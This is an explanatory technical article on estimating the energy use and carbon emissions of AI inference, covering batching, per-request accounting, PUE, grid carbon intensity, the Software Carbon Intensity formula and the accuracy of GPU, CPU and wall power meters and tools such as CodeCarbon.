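# Measuring the Carbon Footprint of AI Inference: Energy Meters, Grid Carbon Intensity and the Software Carbon Intensity Standard

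## How running an AI model causes emissions

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce an output, such as an answer to a question typed into a chatbot. It follows training, the long computation that sets the model's internal numbers. Inference causes greenhouse gas emissions in two ways. Servers use electricity while they run the model, and most grids burn some coal or gas to generate it, which causes *operational emissions*. *Embodied emissions* come from making the servers, including mining the raw materials and manufacturing the chips, and from disposing of them. Both are measured in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent (gCO2e), a unit that puts methane and the other greenhouse gases on the same scale as carbon dioxide.

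An ordinary text question causes few emissions, usually a gram or less, but people send a great many of them. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, puts the electricity use of all the world's data centres at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, a total that covers much besides AI. A simple text query accounts for very little of this, but the IEA adds that video generation, reasoning and agentic tasks (in which a model works through many steps on its own) can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query. No single figure for "an AI query" could cover that range, so anyone who wants a figure has to work it out for a particular kind of request on particular machines.

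### One request, step by step

Suppose a user pastes a page of a contract into a chatbot and asks for a summary. The request travels over the internet to a data centre, where software splits the text into *tokens*, the short words and word fragments that language models process. In this example, the page and the question come to 1,000 tokens and the summary will run to 300. A scheduler then sends the request to a server, a computer with ordinary processors, memory and several *accelerators*. Accelerators are the chips that do most of the model's arithmetic, usually graphics processing units (GPUs) or, at Google, the company's own TPUs.

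The work on the accelerator has two phases. During *prefill*, the model processes all 1,000 input tokens in parallel and stores intermediate results in a key-value (KV) cache to avoid recomputing them. Prefill ends with the first token of the summary. The model then generates the remaining 299 tokens in the *decode* phase, with one pass through the model for each, because each token depends on all the tokens before it.

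*The Cost of Context* (2026) describes prefill as compute-bound, meaning the GPU's arithmetic units are fully busy and limit its speed. Decode is memory-bound because the GPU spends most of its time fetching the model's weights and the cache from memory. Prefill therefore draws high power briefly, while decode draws less power over many steps.

### Power, energy and the batch

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, and one watt is one joule per second. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the accelerator producing the contract summary draws 600 watts during a half-second prefill and 400 watts during a nine-second decode. Prefill uses 300 joules, while decode uses 3,600 joules, twelve times as much despite the lower power. An energy of 3,600 joules is one watt-hour (Wh), the energy of one watt sustained for an hour. A thousand watt-hours make a kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit used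 in electricity bills and grid statistics. Calculating emissions from the wattage on a chip's data sheet therefore also requires knowing how long the chip runs.

Giving one user an accelerator for nine seconds would be wasteful, so operators process many requests together in a *batch*. With continuous batching, a new request replaces each one that finishes, which keeps the chip full. Yang and Armour (2026) explain in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* that power rises as the batch grows, but output rises much faster. Energy per token therefore falls until the requests' caches fill the available memory. In the example, if twenty similar requests shared the nine seconds of decode and raised the power to 500 watts, the total would be 4,500 joules, or 225 joules each instead of 3,600.

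Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, put this into a short equation. For a batch whose requests each produce N output tokens,

E(N) = E_fixed + N × E_step

E_fixed is the energy used for prefill and setup, which does not depend on the length of the answer. E_step is the energy of one decode step for the whole batch. Dividing E(N) by the number of requests gives the energy per request, and dividing that by N gives the energy per output token.

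In one experiment, Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model from Meta, ran on an Nvidia H200 GPU with a batch of sixteen requests, each containing about 4,000 input tokens. The batch used 1.19 kilojoules when the answers were 10 tokens long and 5.93 kilojoules when they were 512 tokens long. A straight line through those two points gives a fixed energy use of about 1.1 kilojoules, plus about 9.4 joules for each step, which adds one token to every answer. Each request therefore used nearly 70 joules before its answer began and about 0.6 joules for each token of the answer.

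Between the short answers and the long ones, energy per token fell from 7.46 joules to 0.72, while energy per request rose fivefold. An operator could lengthen every answer and report a tenfold improvement in energy per token while emitting more carbon for each user served. Energy per request grows only approximately linearly with answer length, because the growing cache can increase the energy used at each step in very long answers.

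Many current models can "think" before answering, which uses energy to produce reasoning tokens that the user may never see. Yang and Armour compared 44 pairs of set-ups that were identical except that one had thinking switched on, and found that thinking multiplied energy by about 3.7 on average. They conclude that energy per token depends on the hardware, the serving software, the batch and the lengths of the prompt and answer, as well as the model.

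### What else draws power

The energy counted so far is only what the accelerator uses. A server also has processors that prepare the work, main memory, network interfaces and fans. *TokenPowerBench* (2025), a benchmark of power use during inference, measures each of these parts where a sensor exists. Outside the server, the building uses electricity for cooling and loses some in converting and distributing power. Operators also keep spare machines switched on to absorb a surge in traffic or take over from a failed server, and these draw power even when idle.

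Google metered the machines running its Gemini assistant in real use and divided their energy among the prompts (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*). The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh, made up as follows.

| Where the energy went | Wh per prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators at work | 0.14 | 58% |
| Processors and memory of the host computer | 0.06 | 25% |
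| Idle machines on standby | 0.02 | 10% |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 0.02 | 8% |

That is about what a 100-watt television uses in nine seconds. The breakdown omits the user's own device and the internet outside Google's data centres, and treats the network inside them as negligible for a text prompt. The ratio of the total to the accelerator figure, 1.72, is probably its most useful number, because many published measurements cover only the accelerator.

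The 0.24 Wh figure is a company's account of its own product, and because it is a median, it doesn't show how much energy long, heavy prompts use. Elsworth and colleagues found that energy per median prompt had fallen 33-fold in the twelve months before May 2025, so there is little reason to expect the same figure to hold at the end of 2026.

Data centre operators measure a site's energy overhead by its *power usage effectiveness* (PUE), the total energy the site uses divided by the energy that reaches the computing equipment. A site with no overhead would have a PUE of 1.0. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a post on the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's site, gives the example of a PUE of 1.2, at which every kilowatt-hour of computing needs another 0.2 for cooling, fans, pumps and power losses. Google reports 1.09 across its fleet, and Uptime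 Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) gives an industry average of 1.52. The same server doing the same work would therefore use about 39% more electricity at the average site than at Google's. The industry average counts every facility equally, so it leans towards old, small buildings. Uptime Institute gets 1.36 when it weights sites by capacity, and new sites routinely report 1.3 or less.

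### From electricity to grams

The emissions from a kilowatt-hour of electricity depend on its source. *Grid carbon intensity* is the grams of CO2e a grid emits per kilowatt-hour. A realistic round figure is 400, since the grids that supply Google's data centres averaged 366 in 2023 and 345 in 2024. At 400 g/kWh, a request that uses 1 Wh (0.001 kWh) causes 0.4 g of operational emissions.

The full calculation adds the hardware and divides by the work done:

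((E × I) + M) per R

E is the energy in kilowatt-hours and I is the carbon intensity of the grid in grams per kilowatt-hour, so E × I gives the operational emissions. M is the share of the hardware's embodied emissions assigned to this piece of work, in grams. R is the *functional unit* that the emissions are divided by, such as a request, a token or a finished task. The formula comes from the Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification*, a standard for scoring any kind of software. The standard also sets rules for each term.

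For example, a server that draws a steady kilowatt, including its share of the cooling, answers 1,000 requests in an hour. Its energy use (E) is 1 kWh, and at a grid carbon intensity (I) of 400 g/kWh, that causes 400 g of emissions. For the hardware's share (M), the specification gives the example of a device whose manufacture and disposal emit 1,000 kg and which lasts four years, or 35,040 hours, so one hour's share is about 28.5 g. The total for the hour is 428.5 g, or about 0.43 g per request.

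The result is sensitive to the inputs. On a very clean grid, at 40 g/kWh, the same request comes to 0.07 g, and the hardware's share rises from 7% of the total to more than 40%. If the server runs the same model at the same power but receives only 500 requests in the hour, each one accounts for 0.86 g. If R is the token, with 300 tokens to an answer, the first result becomes 1.4 milligrams per token, but total emissions for the hour are unchanged.

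The value of I, the carbon intensity of electricity, is also open to dispute. Elsworth and colleagues estimate that the median Gemini prompt causes 0.03 g of CO2e, of which 0.023 g comes from electricity and 0.010 g from hardware. The electricity figure uses an intensity of 94 g/kWh, which credits Google for the clean power it has contracted to buy. At the local grids' intensity of 345 g/kWh, the same 0.24 Wh would cause 0.083 g. A calculation can also use either a grid's average intensity or its marginal intensity, the emissions that one extra kilowatt-hour causes. Training raises a similar question to manufacturing, since its emissions also occur before the first request arrives. The specification lists it among the supporting systems that a calculation may include.

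### Who needs the number

An engineer tuning a service mostly needs E, the energy it uses. The grid and the building stay the same while she changes the batch size or compresses the model, so emissions would change in proportion to energy and give her no extra information. She needs a meter reading before and after the change, on the same traffic. *Position* (2026), a paper on inference as a process that turns energy into tokens, proposes that researchers report joules per token alongside accuracy and speed, as well as the power delivered after PUE and how heavily the machines were used.

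Joules per token is a misleading measure for buyers choosing between models, because one model may use ten times as many tokens as another to do the same job. Buyers need to know the energy per finished task. Among open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) that scored above 80% on AIME, a mathematics competition, Yang and Armour measured between 1.5 and 50 Wh of GPU energy per correct answer, depending on the model and the hardware. No such measurements are public for the commercial models that most people use. *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (Heatmap News, 2026) reports that no AI company has published how much energy one of its models uses compared with another, so outsiders can only estimate. The Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, estimates that energy use on the same task varies more than thirtyfold between models, and that the cheaper model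 uses more energy in about one comparison in five.

Companies that must report their annual emissions need a total in grams or tonnes that an auditor can trace, but they usually know only how many tokens they bought. According to the sustainability news site Trellis, the carbon accounting company Watershed favours reporting by the token because many firms already count tokens to control costs. BSR, a sustainability business network, warns companies against presenting energy per token as a product's complete footprint. Based on Google's breakdown, a company that multiplied its yearly token count by a laboratory figure for accelerator energy would miss about two-fifths of the electricity and all of the emissions from making the hardware.

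## Power sensors and the software that reads them

The energy figure in a carbon calculation starts as a meter reading. An AI server has several meters, and their readings differ, mostly because they sit at different points between the wall socket and the chip. A wall meter measures the power of the whole machine, including the fans and power supply losses. A sensor on a GPU's circuit board measures only that board's power. Many published figures for inference come from the GPU sensor because reading it requires no extra equipment.

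### The GPU's own sensor

Electrical power is voltage times current. On an Nvidia GPU, current enters the board through shunt resistors, which have a very small, known resistance. The voltage across a shunt is proportional to the current through it, so a monitoring chip can measure that voltage and calculate the power. The reading covers the whole board, including the GPU's memory, because the shunts sit where electricity enters. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, took several cards apart and found shunts on most cards made since about 2012. Older and cheaper cards estimate their power from how busy the parts of the chip are.

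Programs read the sensor through the Nvidia Management Library (NVML). The command-line tool nvidia-smi, which comes with the driver, calls NVML and prints the result. Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) collects the same kind of readings across a fleet of machines. All three use the same sensor, so changing tools doesn't remove its errors, but it can change how often readings arrive. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) gives the shortest interval between readings as 100 milliseconds for DCGM and one second for nvidia-smi's continuous monitoring mode.

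NVML reports power in milliwatts and has a separate counter that keeps a running total of energy in millijoules. The two are easy to confuse. To measure a job's energy use, a program reads the counter before and after the job and subtracts. On the H100 and H200, the power value is an average over the past second, so Vellaisamy and colleagues took their energy results from the counter and used the power readings, polled about every 50 milliseconds, only for diagnosis. The counter doesn't need frequent readings because it keeps adding up energy between them. In *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) followed 208 H100s for four weeks with one reading a minute.

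*Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) reports that data-centre GPUs have the counter, but the workstation and consumer cards that most academic groups own do not. The researchers' server cards, from Nvidia's recent Blackwell generation, did have it, but nvidia-smi's list of fields suggested otherwise, and they found it only by calling NVML directly. Their software stores the measurement method with every energy value and never accepts a zero as a measurement. Rejecting zeros is sensible because a stuck counter could make any program appear to use no energy.

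AMD's GPUs also offer both a power reading and an energy counter. According to *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026), the power value on the MI250X is a running average, and AMD's tools expose a separate energy counter for each GPU.

### Meters for the rest of the server

Intel processors keep energy counters that software reads through an interface called Running Average Power Limit (RAPL). The counters cover the processor and, on servers, the main memory. They update about every millisecond, and *Calibrating Microgrid Simulations for Energy-Aware Computing Systems* (2026) cites tests in which the error was within 2 watts 95% of the time. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a 99% correlation between RAPL and wall power on Intel processors but reports finding no similar evidence for AMD processors. The correlation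 alone doesn't show that RAPL is accurate, because a meter that always read 30% low could have the same correlation. Reading RAPL usually requires administrator rights, which is one reason people don't use it.

Servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff administer the machine remotely. It reports the power of the whole server through an interface called IPMI. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) read this controller once a second, and NVML and RAPL ten times a second, on a machine with two Blackwell GPUs and two large Intel processors. The machine drew an average of 1,406 watts while running Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, as an agent on coding tasks.

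| Part of the server | Watts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Two GPUs | 785 | 55.9% |
| Two processors | 333 | 23.7% |
| Main memory | 14 | 1.0% |
| Everything else | 274 | 19.5% |

Measuring only the GPUs would have missed 44% of the energy, and between 41% and 45% on the other workloads the team tried. "Everything else" is the controller's total minus the metered parts. Luo and colleagues attribute about half of it to fans and most of the rest to power conversion losses. The controller's figure for processor power agreed with RAPL to within 0.6%, but nobody checked its total against an external meter.

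The split was also measured on only one machine, which had two 330-watt processors for just two GPUs. A server with eight GPUs would probably use a smaller share of its energy on processors. Even so, the measurements cast doubt on small fixed corrections. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (Johnson, 2026) adds 25% to GPU energy to account for the rest of the server, but the right addition for the machine that Luo and colleagues measured was 70% to 80%.

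A wall meter avoids this problem because it sits between the plug and the socket and measures everything the machine draws. In a data centre, the equivalent is a power distribution unit in the rack that meters each outlet. Both give only a total, which includes the power used by anything else the machine is doing. They cannot separate the GPU's power use from the processor's, or one user's request from another's.

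A researcher can measure power between the wall and the chip by inserting a probe into the cables that feed the GPU. Yang and colleagues logged 5,000 readings a second this way, and the Accelerated Computing research group has released PowerSensor3, an open-hardware probe that works with GPUs, network cards and other devices. Few people use such probes because, as *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) explains, external meters need dedicated equipment and don't scale easily to large clusters.

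### Turning samples into energy

Where there is no energy counter, software has to build the energy figure out of power readings. It records the power P at a series of times t and adds up the area under the curve. The usual method is the trapezoidal rule, which takes the average of two neighbouring readings, multiplies it by the time between them, and sums the results:

E ≈ Σ ½ × (P_i + P_{i+1}) × (t_{i+1} − t_i)

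A job rarely starts or ends exactly when a sample arrives, so the software also has to estimate the power at those two moments. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) does this by interpolating between the nearest samples. The experiment sampled one machine ten times a second and the other once a second, and the longest gaps between samples were 0.18 and 1.04 seconds respectively. More papers should report their longest gap.

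Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a GPU idles at 100 watts. A short request raises its power to 500 watts for 0.4 seconds, from 1.32 to 1.72 seconds into a three-second recording. The true energy is 3 × 100 joules at idle power plus 0.4 × 400 joules for the extra power during the burst, or 460 joules.

A sensor that measures instantaneous power once a second takes readings at 0, 1, 2 and 3 seconds. All four are 100 watts, so the total is 300 joules and the request appears to have used no extra energy. If the request starts half a second later, the reading at 2 seconds falls inside the burst. The trapezoidal rule then spreads that 500 watts over the seconds on either side, and the total rises to 700 joules. With ten samples a second, four readings fall inside the original burst and the total is the correct 460 joules.

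The slow sensor gives the right answer on average if requests start at random moments. In that case, 40% of requests coincide with a sample and appear to use 400 extra joules each, while the other 60% appear to use none. The average is 160 joules, which is the true figure. Averaging many repeated measurements therefore corrects the large error in a single one.

Averaging causes a different error, which faster sampling doesn't fix. Suppose the sensor reports the average power over the past second. By the end of the 0.4-second burst, its reading has climbed only to 260 watts. Adding up the readings during the burst gives 72 joules, but the GPU used 200. The missing energy appears in readings taken after the request has finished, when the software has stopped recording.

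Researchers get around this by making the work last longer. *Kareus* (2026), a system for saving energy in training, repeats each piece of work for five seconds before recording a measurement. It then lets the GPU cool for five seconds, because power also depends on temperature and leftover heat from one test would bias the next.

The same limits apply to figures for single tokens. Solovyeva and Castor (2026), in *Towards Green AI*, sampled GPU energy every 0.1 seconds and matched it to the time each token appeared. The model that Luo and colleagues ran produced about 48 tokens a second on reasoning tasks. At that speed, each sample covers nearly five tokens, so energy figures for individual tokens are mostly interpolated. Averages over a whole answer are more reliable.

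### A sensor that measures a quarter of the time

Another problem is that the sensors on some of Nvidia's most widely used chips don't measure power continuously, as *Part-time Power Measurements* showed.

Yang and colleagues tested more than 70 GPUs across over 25 models. They wrote a program that switches the GPU between heavy work and sleep at a chosen rate, so that its true power draw forms a square wave, and recorded what nvidia-smi reported. They also attached their external probe to the 20 cards they could physically reach.

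Yang and colleagues first measured how often the power reading changes. A new value appeared every 20 milliseconds on the V100, an older data-centre GPU, and about every 100 on the A100. They then ran a load that alternated between high and low power in a square wave with a period of about 100 milliseconds. If each reading averaged the whole interval, the readings should form a flat line halfway between high and low power, and on the RTX 3090, a gaming card, they did. On the A100 they swung up and down, so each reading had to cover only part of the interval. Yang and colleagues simulated sensors with averaging windows of different lengths and found that a 25-millisecond window best reproduced the A100's readings.

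An A100 measures its power for 25 milliseconds in every 100, so the reading misses any change in power during the other 75. The H100's "instant" reading has the same 25-millisecond window, but its default reading is an average over one second. The V100 measures for 10 milliseconds in every 20.

When a workload draws steady power, the 25 milliseconds the sensor measures represent the other 75 quite well. But if power rises and falls in step with the sensor, the measurement window can keep landing on the same part of the cycle. With a 100-millisecond cycle on the A100, the error had a standard deviation of up to 30%.

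Yang and colleagues also found errors of around 5% of the reading, or 35 watts on a GPU drawing 700, whereas Nvidia's documentation gives an accuracy of within 5 watts. They attribute this to small differences between the resistors, which give each card its own fixed scaling error. A card's readings rise almost perfectly in line with true power, so it is safe to compare two programs on one card, but a difference of a few per cent between two cards means little. The probe isn't a perfect reference, because it misses a supply line that can carry up to 10 watts.

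Finally, the team measured nine ordinary programs, including matrix arithmetic, image compression and three neural networks. Running each one once and trusting nvidia-smi gave an average energy error of 39%, and errors reached 70%. They then followed a stricter procedure:

1. Repeat the program 32 times, or for at least five seconds. On chips that measure only part of the time, insert eight short delays so that the sensor's window falls on different parts of the work.
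2. Carry out four separate trials with random pauses between them.
3. Discard the readings from the start, while the sensor is still catching up, and shift the rest back in time to match the work.

The average error fell to 4.9%. The remaining error matched each card's scale error, so the procedure had removed the timing errors, and only calibration against an external meter could remove the rest.

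The 39% figure describes single program runs measured carelessly. For a server that has been answering requests for an hour, 5% is a better guide, because those conditions are much closer to the repeated test. The larger figure should concern anyone who publishes the energy of one prompt from one run, or who tunes software using the sensor's readings. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which optimising on inaccurate energy data could raise energy use by 84%. Five of the seven earlier studies they examined that relied on these readings gave no details of how they had taken them.

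The experiments used the power readings, not the energy counter, so they don't show whether the counter on an A100 includes the energy used in the missing 75 milliseconds. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* treats the counter as exact, and many recent papers rely on it being at least roughly accurate.

There is little evidence on whether newer chips measure power more accurately, and some of it suggests they don't. The GH200, the most recent design in the study, joins a GPU and a processor in one package. It measured GPU power for only 20 milliseconds in every 100 and processor power for 10. Its "instant GPU" reading included the processor and probably the memory. For the Blackwell generation, Luo and colleagues used the energy counters without checking them against an external meter. In slides from July 2026, DORSAL (2026), a research laboratory at Polytechnique Montréal, called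 the energy reporting of the Blackwell-based RTX 5090 "not particularly well studied" and listed its accuracy under bursty workloads as something to test.

Software updates can change the meaning of a reading too. On cards such as the RTX 3090 and RTX 4090, the same nvidia-smi query returned a one-second average until March 2023, a 100-millisecond average with the next driver, and a one-second average again after that. The same test on identical cards could therefore have given different results, so a careful paper states the driver version.

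### CodeCarbon, Zeus and the cluster tools

Most people who want an energy figure install a package such as CodeCarbon rather than call NVML themselves. CodeCarbon is a free Python tool that records energy use while a program runs and converts it to emissions using the local grid's carbon intensity. It reads GPU power through NVML and processor power through RAPL at an interval the user can set, then adds up the readings over time. It estimates the power of main memory from the amount installed.

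According to *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026), when CodeCarbon can't read the hardware, it assumes that a chip draws 50% of its thermal design power (TDP), the heat that its cooling system must be able to remove. For a 700-watt GPU, that means 350 watts, whether the chip is idle or at full load. In a paper's table, this estimate looks the same as a measurement, so authors should state which parts of their figure came from sensors.

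Software settings also affect the figures. CodeCarbon's "machine" mode counts the whole machine's consumption, while its "process" mode tries to isolate the program under test. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) used process mode, so its figures leave out the substantial idle power of a server with eight H100s. This is reasonable for estimating how much extra energy a program uses, but too low for a carbon footprint, which has to include idle power. *Benchmarking the Energy Savings with Speculative Decoding Strategies* (2026) set PUE to 1.0, which leaves out the building's cooling and power losses. This is fine for comparing methods on one server, but the figures need adjustment before they can be used elsewhere.

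Zeus is a narrower tool that measures GPU energy through NVML. It was first built to save energy in training by searching for the batch size and power limit that use the least energy, and the ML.Energy Leaderboard now uses it to compare generative models. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025) describes it alongside Carbontracker, which also covers the CPU and memory but monitors only some of a training run's passes over the data. Zeus can mark the start and end of a job precisely, but its readings are still limited by the GPU's sensor. For this reason *Kareus*, which uses Zeus, still needs its five-second repetitions.

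Scaphandre and Kepler are for people who run many programs on shared machines. Scaphandre, an agent installed on each host, reads the processor's energy use from RAPL and divides it among the running programs, mainly by how much processor time each one used. Kepler does a similar job for Kubernetes, which many companies use to run software in containers across a cluster.

Dividing power among containers by their processor time works acceptably for web servers and databases but badly for a language model, which may use little processor time while it keeps a GPU at full power. An operator therefore has to add GPU readings and find another rule for dividing them, including how to allocate idle power. No sensor measures one container's share of a chip's power, so the division cannot be checked against a meter.

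### CodeCarbon against a wall meter

CodeCarbon's total for a whole machine is easy to check against an energy meter. In *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, Fischer (2025) plugged a workstation with an Nvidia RTX 4090 into an inexpensive meter and pointed a camera at the display. Software read the digits from photographs taken at the start and end of each test. He tested 30 image classifiers for two minutes each and 20 language models for 15 minutes each, running every test three times. He compared the meter readings with CodeCarbon's estimates and with a static estimate, which multiplies the running time by a fixed power for the hardware.

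CodeCarbon's readings were consistently 20% to 30% too low, often by more than 100 watts, though they were generally higher for models that used more energy. The static estimates ranged from 40% too low for large models to 40% too high for small ones. Part of that error arose because the estimate assumed 300 watts for the GPU, a figure from a popular online calculator, whereas Johnson lists the same card at 450 watts. With the heaviest model, the whole workstation reached 534 watts.

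For nearly all the image classifiers, both methods' errors were more than ten times larger when the models ran on the processor alone.

Fischer tested one computer, but the size of the shortfall is plausible because CodeCarbon does not measure the fans, the power supply or the motherboard. In the server that Luo and colleagues measured, the GPUs, processors and memory together used 80% of the power during coding tasks, and 84% to 88% while it answered a stream of chat requests. A tool that measured those parts perfectly would still underestimate that server's power by 12% to 20%.

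An earlier comparison, *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* (2023), found that CodeCarbon in machine mode reported 80% to 102% of the wall meter's reading on three machines, while Carbontracker reported 64% to 85%. The 102% is doubtful because the wall meter on that machine took only one reading during the experiment. Newer papers mostly rely on tests like these. *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* repeats a figure of about 20% for CodeCarbon's underestimate, and *Benchmarking the Energy Savings with Speculative Decoding Strategies* cites studies from 2023 as evidence that CodeCarbon is suitable.

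Fischer suggests building a constant correction into such tools. On his workstation, the correction would multiply CodeCarbon's figure by between 1.25 and 1.4. The same factor would overshoot on some of the machines in the 2023 comparison. Anyone with access to the machine's plug would do better to measure a typical workload with a wall meter for an hour and calculate a factor for their own machine.

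| Tool | What it covers | How often it samples | Known error |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVML or nvidia-smi power reading | GPU board | New value every 20 to 100 ms; often a one-second average | About 5% on long runs; 39% on average for careless single runs (Yang and colleagues) |
| NVML energy counter | GPU board; missing on many cards | Running total, read at start and end | Not established independently |
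| DCGM | GPUs across a fleet | Every 100 ms at best | Same sensor as NVML |
| RAPL | Processor and, on servers, main memory | About every 1 ms | Within 2 W, 95% of the time, on Intel |
| Management controller | Whole server | Once a second in the test by Luo and colleagues | Processor figure within 0.6% of RAPL; total unchecked |
| Wall or rack meter | Everything plugged in | Depends on the meter | Serves as the reference, but can't separate programs |
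| CodeCarbon | GPU and processor, plus an estimate for memory | Set by the user | 20% to 30% low (Fischer) |
| Zeus | Mainly the GPU | Follows NVML | Same sensor as NVML |
| Scaphandre, Kepler | Processor energy, divided among programs or containers | Set by the operator | Depends on the rule for dividing; no direct check possible |

### Hardware that outsiders cannot reach

All of these methods require access to the machine, but someone who uses a commercial model over the internet receives only text and a token count. To compare such models, Johnson wrote a formula that estimates energy use from token counts and model size. When he checked it against CodeCarbon on a small model he could run himself, the estimates were off by about 40% on average. CodeCarbon itself probably underestimates energy use, so the error against a wall meter could be different.

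Cloud customers have only limited access to power sensors. A customer who rents an entire Nvidia GPU can often run nvidia-smi on it. But the rented server is usually a virtual machine, a slice of a larger computer, and the provider's software normally hides the processor's energy counters and the management controller. The rack meters belong to the provider. *Calibrating Microgrid Simulations for Energy-Aware Computing Systems* describes direct power measurements in public clouds as practically inaccessible, so researchers there use models of power consumption instead.

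Google's TPUs are even harder to measure. NVML works only with Nvidia's products, and Google keeps most of its TPUs in its own data centres, where customers rent time on them but can't fit a probe to the cables or put a meter on the rack. When Google publishes a figure such as 0.24 Wh for a Gemini prompt, outsiders can check its arithmetic and assumptions, but they can't repeat the measurement.

### Half a watt on a MacBook

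Outsiders can, however, check whether a published measurement is plausible. In *GreenBench*, Kannan, Firke and colleagues (2026) ran five open-weight models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on a MacBook Pro with Apple's M4 Pro chip. They read its power every two seconds with powermetrics, a tool built into macOS. Their main result is that the processor and GPU together drew at most 0.47 watts during inference. They conclude from this and an estimate for the rest of the laptop that the Mac is 30 to 40 times more energy-efficient per token than a data-centre GPU.

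The 0.47 watts reported in *GreenBench* is far too low. The GPU's share of it peaked at 0.167 watts. Notebookcheck's *Apple M4 Pro 16-Core GPU*, which covers the same version of the chip and uses the same tool, gives about 25 watts for the GPU alone under heavy load, or about 150 times as much. The Eclectic Light Company's *M4 Pro full on* (2025) gives about 20 watts for the version with 20 GPU cores at its top speed.

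A light workload can't explain the difference. Qwen 2.5, the 7-billion-parameter model in the test, takes up 4.7 gigabytes, and the chip has to read nearly all of that from memory for every token. At the 46 tokens a second that Kannan and colleagues recorded for summaries, that is about 217 gigabytes a second, or 80% of the memory's maximum of 273, so the GPU would not be close to idle. Some of the timings look wrong too, because the 97 tokens a second they recorded for very short answers would need 455 gigabytes a second.

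A rough calculation from the physics of the chip also suggests that the reported GPU power is too low. In *Powermetrics GPU power vs system DC power discrepancy on M4 Max*, a user of Apple's developer forum estimates that a related chip, the M4 Max, uses about 2.7 trillionths of a joule per arithmetic operation and 5 trillionths per byte moved within the chip. Qwen 2.5 needs roughly 14 billion operations per token. At 46 tokens a second, arithmetic and data movement together would use nearly 3 watts, about 17 times the reported GPU power. These constants are one person's estimates for a different chip, but they would have to be about 17 times too high for the reported figure to be right.

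The readings most likely came from moments when the GPU was doing almost nothing, since the reported peak is only 0.2 watts above the idle baseline. The published data don't confirm this, and a mistake in handling the tool's output is also possible.

Even a correct reading from powermetrics might have been low. In the forum user's test, powermetrics showed the GPU's power rising by 65 watts when a heavy job began, while the whole system's power rose by 179 watts. A wall meter is the obvious remedy for a Mac. Apple's *Mac mini power consumption and thermal output (BTU) information* lists wall power of 5 watts when idle and 140 watts at maximum for a desktop with an M4 Pro chip, so a meter would have shown at once whether the machine was busy.

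Kannan and colleagues acknowledge that their reading leaves out memory, and for comparisons with other hardware they use 10 watts for the whole laptop. They estimated that number, mainly from Apple's specifications, and it is less than half of what the GPU alone can draw. If the GPU ran at 20 to 25 watts, it alone would use 0.34 to 0.42 joules per token running Qwen 2.5 at the average speed they report, 59 tokens a second, compared with their figure of 0.20 for the entire laptop.

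The comparison is also biased towards the Mac, because the data-centre GPU serves one user at a time, at about 4 joules per token. Luo and colleagues measured 0.92 joules per token for a whole server handling many requests together, with a model almost four times the size of Qwen 2.5. A Mac may well use less energy than an H100 serving a single person, but *GreenBench* doesn't support a 30-fold difference.

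The carbon figures contain a mistake separate from the error in the power. Kannan and colleagues report 0.39 milligrams of CO2 per 1,000 tokens for Qwen 2.5 on India's grid. At 0.20 joules each, 1,000 tokens use 200 joules, which by their own equation causes 39 milligrams of CO2 at 708 g/kWh. This mistake makes every carbon figure in the table about 100 times too low.

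## From server power to energy per request

A server's meter measures the total energy the machine used while the meter was running. Calculating the energy per request means dividing that total among the requests. The result depends on how busy the machine was, how the division treats long and short requests, and what other equipment the total includes. These factors can change a published figure severalfold, far more than the few per cent of sensor error in a careful long run.

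### The same server at low and high load

In this invented example, a server draws 2,000 watts with a language model loaded and no requests to process, and each request uses another 150 joules. A real server's power doesn't rise in such a straight line with the request rate.

| Requests per second | Server power | Energy per request | Share due to idle power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,150 W | 2,150 J (0.60 Wh) | 93% |
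| 5 | 2,750 W | 550 J (0.15 Wh) | 73% |
| 20 | 5,000 W | 250 J (0.07 Wh) | 40% |

The busiest server draws more than twice the power of the quietest but uses less than an eighth of the energy per request. If P₀ is the idle power, r the number of requests per second and e the energy that each request adds, then

energy per request = P₀ / r + e

A carbon footprint needs the average energy per request, which includes a share of the 2,000 watts the server draws just by being on. The 150 joules alone are a fair measure of what one more question adds, but if every user counted only those, the requests would not add up to the electricity the server used.

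Operators rarely keep servers fully loaded. *Position* puts the effective utilisation of inference systems at between 0.3 and 0.7. The invented server uses 483 joules per request at 30% of its maximum load (six requests a second) and 293 joules at 70% (fourteen requests a second). If two companies ran the same model on the same hardware, one could use 65% more energy per request than the other because its traffic is less steady.

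### Why energy per token falls as the batch grows

A GPU draws static power whether or not its circuits are doing useful work. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a job that keeps only 60% of a GPU's compute units busy, which wastes about 40% of the static power drawn during the run. A larger batch uses more of the compute units. It also reduces memory traffic per request during decode, because the GPU fetches the model's weights once per step however many requests share that step.

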